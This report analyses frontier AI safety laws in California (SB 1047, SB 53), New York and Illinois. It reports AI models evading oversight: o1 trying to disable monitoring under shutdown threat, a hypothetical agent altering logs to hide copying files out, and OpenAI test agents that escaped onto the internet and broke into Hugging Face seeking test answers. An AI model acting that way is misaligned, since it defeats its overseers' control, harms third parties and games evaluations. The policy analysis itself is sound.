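| Do not retaliate against whistleblowers | Supports protection, with its scope left open |
| Take reasonable care | Recommends no standard of care |
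| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No recommendation |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | No recommendation |

Nor did the group propose that the state approve models before release, which SB 1047 had not required either.

Bommasani and colleagues did not argue that any of the missing duties was a bad idea. Their silence about shutdown is surprising because they cite a relevant experiment. Testers indicated to OpenAI's o1 model that it would be shut down if it pursued its goal and that it was being monitored. The model tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. Bommasani and colleagues thought this behaviour probably posed no immediate danger, but took it as a sign that future models might be hard to keep under control. They recommended more transparency and oversight but did not discuss whether companies should be required to be able to shut a model down.

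The closest thing in the report to approval before release is an incentive to test. A developer that tested its model thoroughly before release and published a summary could be excused from some mandatory incident reports. A developer could also skip the tests and accept the reporting duty.

The narrow remit may explain some of these omissions. The three academics had promised not to take sides on legislation, so they were unlikely to endorse the most disputed parts of a bill that the governor had just vetoed. They also had to write something that both Li and SB 1047's supporters could accept. Disclosure suited that purpose because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that they want to know more.

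The omissions mattered because the report became the starting point for the next bill, SB 53. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) described SB 53 as building on the group's recommendations when Newsom signed it in September 2025. Wiener could cite the report to support published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but he would have had to argue for restoring the shutdown duty or the release ban without it.

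## SB 53: publication and incident reporting without an approval step

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). By its first committee hearing in March, the bill had two main parts, both taken from SB 1047. One protected employees of AI developers who reported catastrophic dangers. The other created a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups that can't afford the hardware large companies use. Neither part required a developer to do anything before training or releasing a model.

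The committee analysis in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) records no opposition at that stage. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

### The summer amendments

Newsom's working group published its final report three weeks later, and on 8 July Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill. Large developers would have to publish a detailed safety and security protocol, issue a report with each new model, and tell the attorney general about serious incidents within 15 days. Wiener ended one social media message about the amendments with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

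The Assembly's privacy committee heard the new version on 16 July, and Wiener agreed to make it stricter. The additions in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) included:

- a yearly outside audit, starting in 2030
- a report to the attorney general the first time a model reached one of the danger thresholds in the developer's own protocol
- a public statement of whether the developer could promptly shut down the copies of a model that it controlled
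- a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that put lives at immediate risk
- fines of up to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that created a serious danger

The shutdown clause required disclosure only. A developer with no way to shut down its model could have complied by admitting it.

The auditor would have assessed whether the company had substantially followed its protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to audit. The committee's staff compared a system without outside checks to letting students grade their own exams. But they accepted that few firms could yet do such audits, and chose 2030 as the start date to give the market four years to grow.

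The audit clause lasted less than two months. It was gone by 5 September, and the bill summaries on CalMatters suggest that the amendments of 2 September removed it. The bill also dropped the shutdown statement and the report on danger thresholds. The September text moved incident reports from the attorney general to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general also lost the power to change which developers the law covers, and the Department of Technology will instead recommend changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

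The bill had changed so much that the privacy committee held an unusual second hearing on it on 11 September (CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025)). The committee approved it 12–1. The Assembly passed it 59–7 the next day, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

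### Which developers it covers

Most of SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025). It would therefore apply when Tamarack, the fictional company from the earlier sections, releases its model that February.

Section 22757.11 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, which Heim and Koessler would have left out. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 sets no minimum training cost, so a fall in chip prices can't free a developer from its duties.

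The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A large technology company therefore can't avoid these duties by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary.

Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a company could raise $2 billion, spend it all on training a frontier model, and have only the lighter duties because it still had little revenue. SB 1047 would have treated that company like any other developer of a covered model. The working group had warned about this weakness in thresholds based on a developer's characteristics.

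If Tamarack earned $700 million in 2025, it would be a large frontier developer. Its duties would mostly concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
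- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition is clearer than SB 1047's list of critical harms because it sets a casualty threshold and has no open-ended last item. It is also narrower, especially for hacking. Suppose a criminal gang uses Tamarack's model to plan an attack on a power grid. If the gang directs every step itself, the attack falls outside the definition, however much damage it does. SB 1047 would have covered a sufficiently harmful attack on critical infrastructure if the model had supplied precise instructions.

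### The frontier AI framework

Under section 22757.12(a), Tamarack must write a frontier AI framework, publish it, put it into practice and comply with it. The document has to describe the company's approach to ten topics, which cover:

- national and international standards, and the industry's best practices
- the thresholds for deciding that a model has dangerous capabilities, and how the company tests for them
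- safeguards, and how the company reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
- the use of outside assessors
- security for the weights of unreleased models
- how the company finds and responds to critical safety incidents
- risks from using models inside the company, including a model that gets round its overseers
- internal governance, and when the company will update the framework

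Tamarack must cover every topic, but the statute sets few requirements for what it writes about each one. The July bill required developers to describe their procedures "in specific detail", but the final text omits those words. For example, Tamarack could probably write that it hires outside assessors when its managers think it useful.

Tamarack must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 1047 set the same deadline but did not require a public reason, so this is a useful addition. But it seems Tamarack could weaken a rule, release a model under the new rule the next day, and publish the change several weeks later.

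SB 53 sets no requirement that a company must meet before it starts training a model. A large developer with a frontier model on the market will already have a framework when it begins training the next one. But a company training its first frontier model becomes a frontier developer only once training has started. SB 1047 would have required that company to publish a protocol before training began.

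### Reports on release and on internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report can be brief. It must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the intended uses and any general restrictions, but it doesn't have to say whether the model is dangerous.

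As a large developer, Tamarack must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. It can put these in a system card or model card, which developers commonly publish with new models. Tamarack must also explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report, so it has some control over how often it reports.

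The company can redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general a specific right to request that text, but SB 53 does not.

Using a model in-house doesn't trigger a transparency report. Under section 22757.12(d), Tamarack must instead send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The July bill would have made these assessments public, but the enacted law keeps the summaries confidential. SB 53 gives the office no power to stop the use they describe. SB 1047 would have required a safety assessment before most internal use.

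Section 22757.12(e) bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If Tamarack's tests found that its model could coach a novice through making a nerve agent, and the company published a summary describing the model as safe, it would break this rule even if nobody made the weapon.

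### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The definition covers:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, if it results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises.
3. Loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury.
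4. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three kinds of incident all require harm. Under the first, Tamarack would have to report a theft of its weights only if the theft led to someone's death or injury. SB 1047 had no such condition, and SB 53's July text would have covered the theft itself.

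The fourth kind is the only one that can apply before anyone is hurt. It could cover a model that, while working on Tamarack's own software, altered the activity logs to hide from its overseers that it was copying files to an outside server. But an incident doesn't count if it happened in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour, so the experiment in which OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its monitoring would probably not have counted. The requirement to show increased catastrophic risk, which was not in the July version, leaves a developer more room to conclude that a worrying episode is not reportable.

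If Tamarack discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047. The shorter deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so it doesn't cover a theft of weights that has not yet led to an injury.

Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. It keeps individual reports out of public records and, from 2027, publishes an anonymised summary each year. It can also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule at least as strict as California's.

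### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

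If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, which makes it harder to invent a reason afterwards.

These protections do not cover contractors or unpaid advisers, whom both SB 1047 and the July version of SB 53 included. An outside tester for Tamarack who warned the attorney general about a broken safety filter could not rely on SB 53's protections. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees in other jobs who report illegal conduct.

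### Penalties

Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation, when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty section doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so they have duties without a stated fine. It also doesn't mention injunctions or damages, which SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $20 million for Tamarack's first violation, but only after harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the state can fine Tamarack for skipping a promised test even if the model turns out to be harmless.

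### The two bills compared

Most of the duties below would have applied to Tamarack under SB 1047. The SB 53 column assumes that Tamarack is a large frontier developer.

| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Before training, with protections good enough to amount to reasonable care | Framework on ten topics, with no required standard and no deadline before training | Weakened |
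| Follow the plan | Required | Required | Kept |
| Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Required | No such duty | Dropped |
| Protect the model from theft and misuse | Reasonable cybersecurity before training | Describe the security of unreleased weights, and follow the description | Weakened |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Required before training | No such duty | Dropped |
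| Assess the model before use | Required before release and most internal use | Assess as the framework provides | Weakened |
| Hold back an unreasonably risky model | Required | No such duty | Dropped |
| Publish a report at release | No such duty | Required | New |
| Report to the state on internal use | No separate report | Summaries of any assessments, normally every three months | New |
| Send a signed statement of compliance | Within 30 days of first use or release, then yearly | No such duty | Dropped |
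| Hire an outside auditor | Yearly from 2026 | Disclose how far outside evaluators were involved | Dropped |
| Report incidents | Within 72 hours, including some thefts and failures that had hurt nobody | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk, mostly after harm | Weakened |
| Avoid misleading statements about risk | No ban beyond existing law | Separate ban | New |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and advisers who work on risk | Employees who work on incident risk | Weakened |
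| Check customers who rent large amounts of computing | Required of cluster operators | No such duty | Dropped |
| Get the state's approval before release | No such duty | No such duty | Unchanged |

The legislature kept the idea of care in the findings at the start of SB 53, where it wrote that collective safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. These findings explain why the legislature passed the law but do not create a duty that the attorney general can enforce.

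### Publishing at release is not permission to release

Tamarack can post its transparency report and begin selling access to the model at the same moment. No official has to read or approve the report first, and the Office of Emergency Services cannot reject it or order a delay.

Suppose Tamarack discloses in the report that the model can help a novice make a nerve agent and that its filter does not reliably prevent this. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court to enforce the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Under SB 53, an accurate and complete report satisfies the publication duty even if its findings are alarming, so whether Tamarack can lawfully release the model depends mainly on what it promised in its own framework.

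If Tamarack promised not to release a model whose filters its testers could defeat, the release is a violation and the attorney general can sue. If it promised only that senior managers would review the results and weigh the risks against the benefits, the release probably complies, provided the managers held the review. The attorney general can't win under SB 53 just by showing that their decision was reckless.

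If Tamarack's framework omitted a required topic, such as how it identifies dangerous capabilities, the attorney general could argue that Tamarack had failed to publish a compliant document. A court might also reject a framework consisting only of empty phrases, because the statute defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". But that argument would be much harder to make against a document with real procedures but low standards.

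A weak framework could still hurt Tamarack after an accident. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so injured people could sue for negligence and point out that Tamarack's rivals had published stricter rules. The risk of a lawsuit gives the company some reason to keep up with its competitors, though it doesn't let the state stop the release.

### Why the bill took this form

Most of SB 53 draws on the working group's report. The bill's sponsors (Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) defended its published protocols, test results, incident reports and whistleblower protections by citing a recommendation in the report for each. Newsom had commissioned the report, which made it hard for him to dismiss these ideas as lacking evidence.

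But the report can't explain why the audit clause was removed. The working group had supported outside assessment, and the privacy committee's staff quoted the group at length when they added the audit. Concern about a shortage of auditors doesn't fully explain the removal either, because the 2030 start date already addressed it.

A second veto was a more serious threat. By early September, the outcome clearly depended on Newsom. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published at that time, listed the removal of SB 1047's most controversial provision among the reasons he might sign. Both of SB 53's final floor votes exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but Wiener could not count on an override. This evidence is circumstantial and does not show that Newsom asked for any particular cut.

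Opponents also used the veto against the new bill. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations quoted Newsom's warning about small, specialised models and argued that SB 53 repeated SB 1047's mistake. The coalition opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. Its letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, can be compared with the law that Newsom signed:

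| The coalition's position in July | The signed law |
|---|---|
| Accept existing model cards, with high-level summaries of tests | Accepts system and model cards, and requires only summaries |
| Do not require "specific detail" about tests and security | Does not require it |
| Do not define contractors as employees for whistleblowing | Covers certain employees only |
| Remove "scheme, or course of conduct" from the definition of catastrophic risk | Covers harm from a single incident |
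| Do not let the attorney general alone decide who is covered | Leaves changes to the legislature |
| Ban false statements only if they are intentional or reckless | Exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Give companies at least 60 days to correct violations | Gives no such period |
| Base coverage on a model's risk, not a developer's size | Uses training compute and revenue |

The coalition got most of what it wanted in the first six rows and neither of its requests in the last two. This is fairly strong evidence that the industry's objections influenced the September text, though others may have asked for some of the same changes. The concessions did not win the coalition over. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses still listed the Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and the trade group TechNet as opponents on 9 September, four days after the last amendments.

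Some of the opposition was out of date, as it had been in 2024. The Chamber of Progress attacked the July version of SB 53 for using a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which had been in the March version but was no longer in the bill.

Anthropic supported SB 53. It preferred federal rules but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington", according to *The U.S.'s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency*. The bill closely resembles what Anthropic had requested in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, including the 15-day deadline for incident reports and the whistleblower rules limited to employees.

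Anthropic had some direct influence on the compromise, though the resemblance does not prove that the company wrote it. The privacy committee's staff cited Anthropic's July 2025 transparency proposal when they added a revenue threshold of $100 million, which later rose to $500 million. But SB 53 leaves out the liability for poor safety plans that Anthropic had proposed in 2024.

OpenAI complained that regulation was "stifling innovation". Transformer argued that this complaint had become even weaker after the September amendments, which removed the audits and limited the bill to the state's biggest technology companies. That is a reasonable judgement about the cost of compliance, but it would not address an objection to state regulation itself, which OpenAI had raised when it opposed SB 1047.

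Meta's position on SB 53 is less clear. Senator Wiener's office listed Meta with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had made voluntary safety commitments, and presented SB 53 as a way to turn those commitments into law. Meta had therefore already promised some of what the bill required, but this does not mean it wanted to be legally bound by those promises.

These voluntary commitments also made disclosure an easy choice for legislators. The large developers already published safety frameworks and model cards, so a law requiring both would add little work. The privacy committee's staff quoted two examples from 2025. Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. But the staff found that model cards varied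 widely in detail, which could make one model look safer than another only because its developer had published more.

### The case for disclosure

SB 53's defenders can repeat Anthropic's 2024 argument that safety practices were too unsettled for a prescriptive law. If the legislature had required a particular biological test, companies might have had to keep running it after their scientists found a better one. Under SB 53, Tamarack can switch to the better test as soon as it updates its framework.

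The Chamber of Commerce's coalition similarly argued that a published protocol should not tie a developer to an inferior safeguard. It also feared that too much detail would help attackers, and compared the July bill to making a bank publish the locations of its security cameras. Both concerns were reasonable, and the final law largely addresses them by letting developers publish summaries, redact sensitive passages and revise their frameworks.

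SB 53 also makes voluntary promises enforceable. Before 2026, a company that promised four weeks of biological testing and did only two days mainly risked embarrassment. Now a large developer can be fined for breaking such a promise in its framework, and it must publicly explain the change if it removes the promise. Rivals, journalists and researchers can compare frameworks, and legislators can see which practices have become common before deciding whether to require them.

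This argument is strongest for companies that already have serious safety policies. Without SB 53, they might skip parts of those policies when a competitor is about to launch a better model. The law gives their safety staff a legal reason to refuse.

### The case against relying on disclosure

SB 53's main weakness is that developers set the standard by which the state judges them. The law can even reward vague standards, because it is easier to show that a company broke a precise promise. If a developer promises to delay any release when more than 5% of attacks get past its filter, the attorney general can check the test results against that figure, but a promise of "appropriate" protection leaves much less to check. The July bill required specific detail and an auditor who would report unclear passages, but the legislature removed both requirements.

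Competition may help, as the working group hoped, but most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not the developer's customers. A software company choosing between two models may care far more about price and reliability than about whether one of them could help a stranger make a virus.

Disclosure also depends on companies looking for problems and reporting them honestly. SB 53 bans misleading statements, but no independent person routinely checks the test results behind a summary. A whistleblower might reveal that a summary is false. A summary of weak tests is harder to challenge because it can be accurate. For example, Tamarack could test for two days, find nothing and disclose how long it tested without misleading anyone.

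Supporters of SB 1047 had worried most about careless companies. SB 53 requires large developers to publicly describe their approach to safety, which the law did not require before. But a company can describe a careless approach, follow it, and still release its model.

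## New York's RAISE Act and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, about four weeks before Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill. The act included a release ban much like SB 1047's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to remove the ban. New York's experience helps show whether the retreat from SB 1047 was peculiar to California and its governor.

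### What the legislature passed in June 2025

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill. Bores, who had worked in the technology industry, thought AI companies were failing to honor the spirit of their 2023 promises to the White House, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. In his first memo on the bill, he asked for a safety plan, an outside review of it, protection for employees who flag risks, and disclosure of major incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that legislators dropped the outside review and the employee protections before the vote. Bores's office believed that state labour law already provided most of those protections. The text that passed does not require a yearly audit, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York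 Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists one among the act's duties.

Section 1421(2) of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". As under SB 1047, the ban extended to most in-house use, and only a court could have overruled the developer's judgement.

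Transformer and MultiState both describe the ban as applying when a developer's own assessment finds the risk unreasonable. The act's text is stricter because it doesn't mention the developer's opinion. Tamarack, the fictional company from earlier sections, could not have escaped the ban by running weak tests that found nothing.

In other ways the ban was narrower than SB 1047's. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. If another person did the harm, it counted only if three things were true:

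- the developer's activities were a substantial factor
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm

If Tamarack's model could coach a novice through making a nerve agent, Tamarack's lawyers would have argued that a terrorist attack was a possible but not a probable consequence of releasing it. A judge might have disagreed, but the wording gave developers a decent defence in the kind of case the bill's supporters feared most.

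Enforcement would have been stronger than under SB 1047 in one respect. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as well as an injunction, without showing that anyone had been hurt or was about to be. The bill also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. This partly addressed Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored small but dangerous models.

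Before deployment, a developer also had to publish a safety protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Unlike SB 1047, the bill required nothing before training and did not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

### The deal with Hochul

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature then passes a second bill with changes, called chapter amendments. On 9 December 2025 Hochul sent the RAISE Act back with all its text crossed out and a near copy of SB 53 in its place, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). At first she treated this as her best offer, and legislators refused it. They won back several provisions, and she signed the bill on 19 December (City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got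 some wins* (2025)).

Gounardes introduced the amendments on 8 January 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March. They repeal and replace the June article and postpone the start date to 1 January 2027. The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after Hochul signed it, so New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases seems to have been formally in force for eight days.

The final text is in the amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed:

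| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Model that poses an unreasonable risk | Developer must not deploy it | No ban |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Small models trained to imitate frontier models | Covered above $5 million in computing | No separate coverage |
| Most in-house use | Counts as deployment | Confidential risk summaries to the state |
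| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunction | Available | Not mentioned |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Supervising office | None | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
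| Registration | None | Required of large developers |

Hochul wrote in her approval message that the June bill would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). That is a fair complaint about "unreasonable risk", which the bill did not define. It doesn't explain why she wanted lower fines, or why the bill had to stop covering small imitations of frontier models, which it defined quite specifically.

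No equally strong rule replaced the release ban. A large developer must instead publish a framework that describes "in detail" how it handles a list of subjects, including how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach but not to do so in detail, so New York's wording gives the attorney general a better argument against a framework of vague promises. But Tamarack could describe a low standard in detail, meet it, and release the model.

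The June bill required developers to publish the protocol before deployment. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, developers no longer have to publish their safety plans before releasing models.

Fines fell by 90%. If Tamarack's annual revenue is $700 million, the maximum fine for a first violation is about half a day's revenue. The loss of the injunction probably matters more, because a fine doesn't take a dangerous model off the market.

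The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although Hochul had proposed California's 15 days. The 72 hours can start before a developer is certain that an incident has happened, once it has good reason to believe so. However, the final text uses California's narrower definition of a reportable incident, under which a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Gounardes's spokesman, Billy Richling, told the San Francisco Public Press that the senator had deliberately written the original rule on stolen weights to close this loophole.

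The Public Press concluded that developers would have to report only after people had died or been injured, or after enormous losses. This is nearly right, but as in SB 53, developers must also report some cases of a model deceiving them, even if no one has been hurt.

### The new office and the registration rule

The new office will receive incident reports, publish a yearly summary from 2028 and charge large developers for its running costs. It can also make rules, including "additional reporting or publication requirements", so it could probably require companies to report stolen weights. Restoring the release ban by rule looks much harder, because the office's power is to implement the act, which no longer limits what a developer may release.

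Section 1428 bars a large developer from acting to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The section lists the statement's contents as the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. It lists nothing about the safety of the company's models and does not make the filing subject to approval. The requirement is therefore a pre-deployment obligation, one that applies even before training, but it is a registration rather than a licence. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of what it owes.

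Gounardes has since tried to give the office more to enforce. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), which he introduced in May, would require the office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". This would restore something close to the June standard, but would apply it to a developer's framework rather than to each release. The Senate's website lists the bill as in committee. Gounardes introduced another bill on the same day as S10456, for outside verification of developers' compliance (New York State Senate, 2026).

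### Who wanted the changes

Industry groups first tried to stop the bill. The technology trade groups NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto it. Transformer found in state and advertising records that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran advertisements against Bores, who was running for Congress.

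Tech:NYC, a trade group, wanted the RAISE Act to look more like California's law. Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, writes that the group held a fundraiser for Hochul, as did the venture investor Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months. But the bill's supporters raised money for her too. An October event that Bores co-hosted brought in nearly $250,000, the Public Press reports, citing *The New York Times*. Donations alone therefore don't explain why one side did better.

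The sequence of events is better evidence of influence. Companies asked for SB 53, Hochul then proposed it almost word for word, and Gounardes says her office insisted on it. "We could not get them to see our point of view on that," he told the Public Press. On the day she signed the act, Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as reducing "patchwork policy".

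Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that lobbyists had argued for matching state laws so that companies know what to expect. This is a good reason for California and New York to use the same definitions and forms, but a weaker reason to drop the release ban, since a company could have complied with both states' laws by not releasing unreasonably risky models.

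The sponsors presented the outcome as a victory. Gounardes told City & State New York that it was "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The RAISE Act is stronger than SB 53 on the reporting deadline, the fines for repeat violations and the supervising office, but unlike SB 53, it doesn't cover whistleblowers. By January Gounardes was more measured, saying he was happy with the result but did not consider the matter finished.

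The retreat extended beyond California. The legislatures of California and New York both passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases, and in each state the governor kept it from becoming a lasting rule. Hochul's removal of the ban from a bill that did reach some smaller models also casts more doubt on Newsom's stated reason for his veto. But the two cases are not independent, because many of the same companies lobbied in both states, and by December 2025 Hochul could offer a signed California law as an alternative to a veto. Newsom's boast the following January that New York had "adopted our approach" was largely right.

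### Federal attempts to block state laws

Legislators in Albany and Sacramento also faced the threat that Congress might block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate removed a proposed 10-year moratorium on such laws from the federal budget bill. Dayen notes that an attempt to add a moratorium to the annual defence policy bill failed late that year.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December that warned states against regulating AI and threatened to sue those that did. Berman and Oberfield consider it an open question whether such suits could succeed. A president can't repeal a state statute by order, so SB 53 stayed in force and Hochul was free to sign the RAISE Act eight days later. But states might now have to defend their AI laws in court. New York's final text applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which MultiState thinks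 could help against a claim that New York is regulating business elsewhere.

Hochul had sent her rewrite to the legislature two days before the order, so the order can't have prompted it, although Trump was already promising to act. Dayen argued that rewrites like hers could make federal pre-emption unnecessary, since the industry would get much of what it wanted from the states.

### Illinois and the return of the audit

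Illinois soon went further than California or New York. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Legislators had removed audit clauses from both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. That opposition had little visible effect on the state's Republican legislators. The Senate passed the bill 52–5 and the House 110–0, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists eleven Republicans among the bill's sponsors.

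Most of the Illinois act follows California's and New York's laws. Large developers must publish a framework, report on new models before deploying them, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use. As in New York, they must also file disclosure statements and pay fees. The act also protects whistleblowers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

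Lawyers disagree about how to describe the three laws together. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard, because developers will operate the same models everywhere. The second description fits the shared core of the laws better. The laws differ mostly in their deadlines, the agencies involved and now the audit.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the audit a move from transparency to verification. The audit addresses a weakness of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because an auditor could discover that a company had broken its own framework even if no employee reported it.

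The audit is a recurring compliance check, so if Tamarack launches a model in February 2028, it doesn't have to wait for an auditor's report, and the auditor may not examine the decision until months later. SB 1047's audits, by contrast, would have covered compliance with its release ban. LegiScan's summary of SB 315 lists no such ban, so an auditor who thought the February launch reckless could still have to report that Tamarack had followed its own framework. Because the act requires publication of audit results, a bad report could embarrass the company into delaying its next model, but by then customers would already be using the first one.

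## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, measured against both California bills

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and announced the incident the next day.

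About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The company said they accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

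The attack happened during testing. OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 and an "even more capable pre-release model", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A law that applied only once a company released a model would not have covered the pre-release model at the time of the attack.

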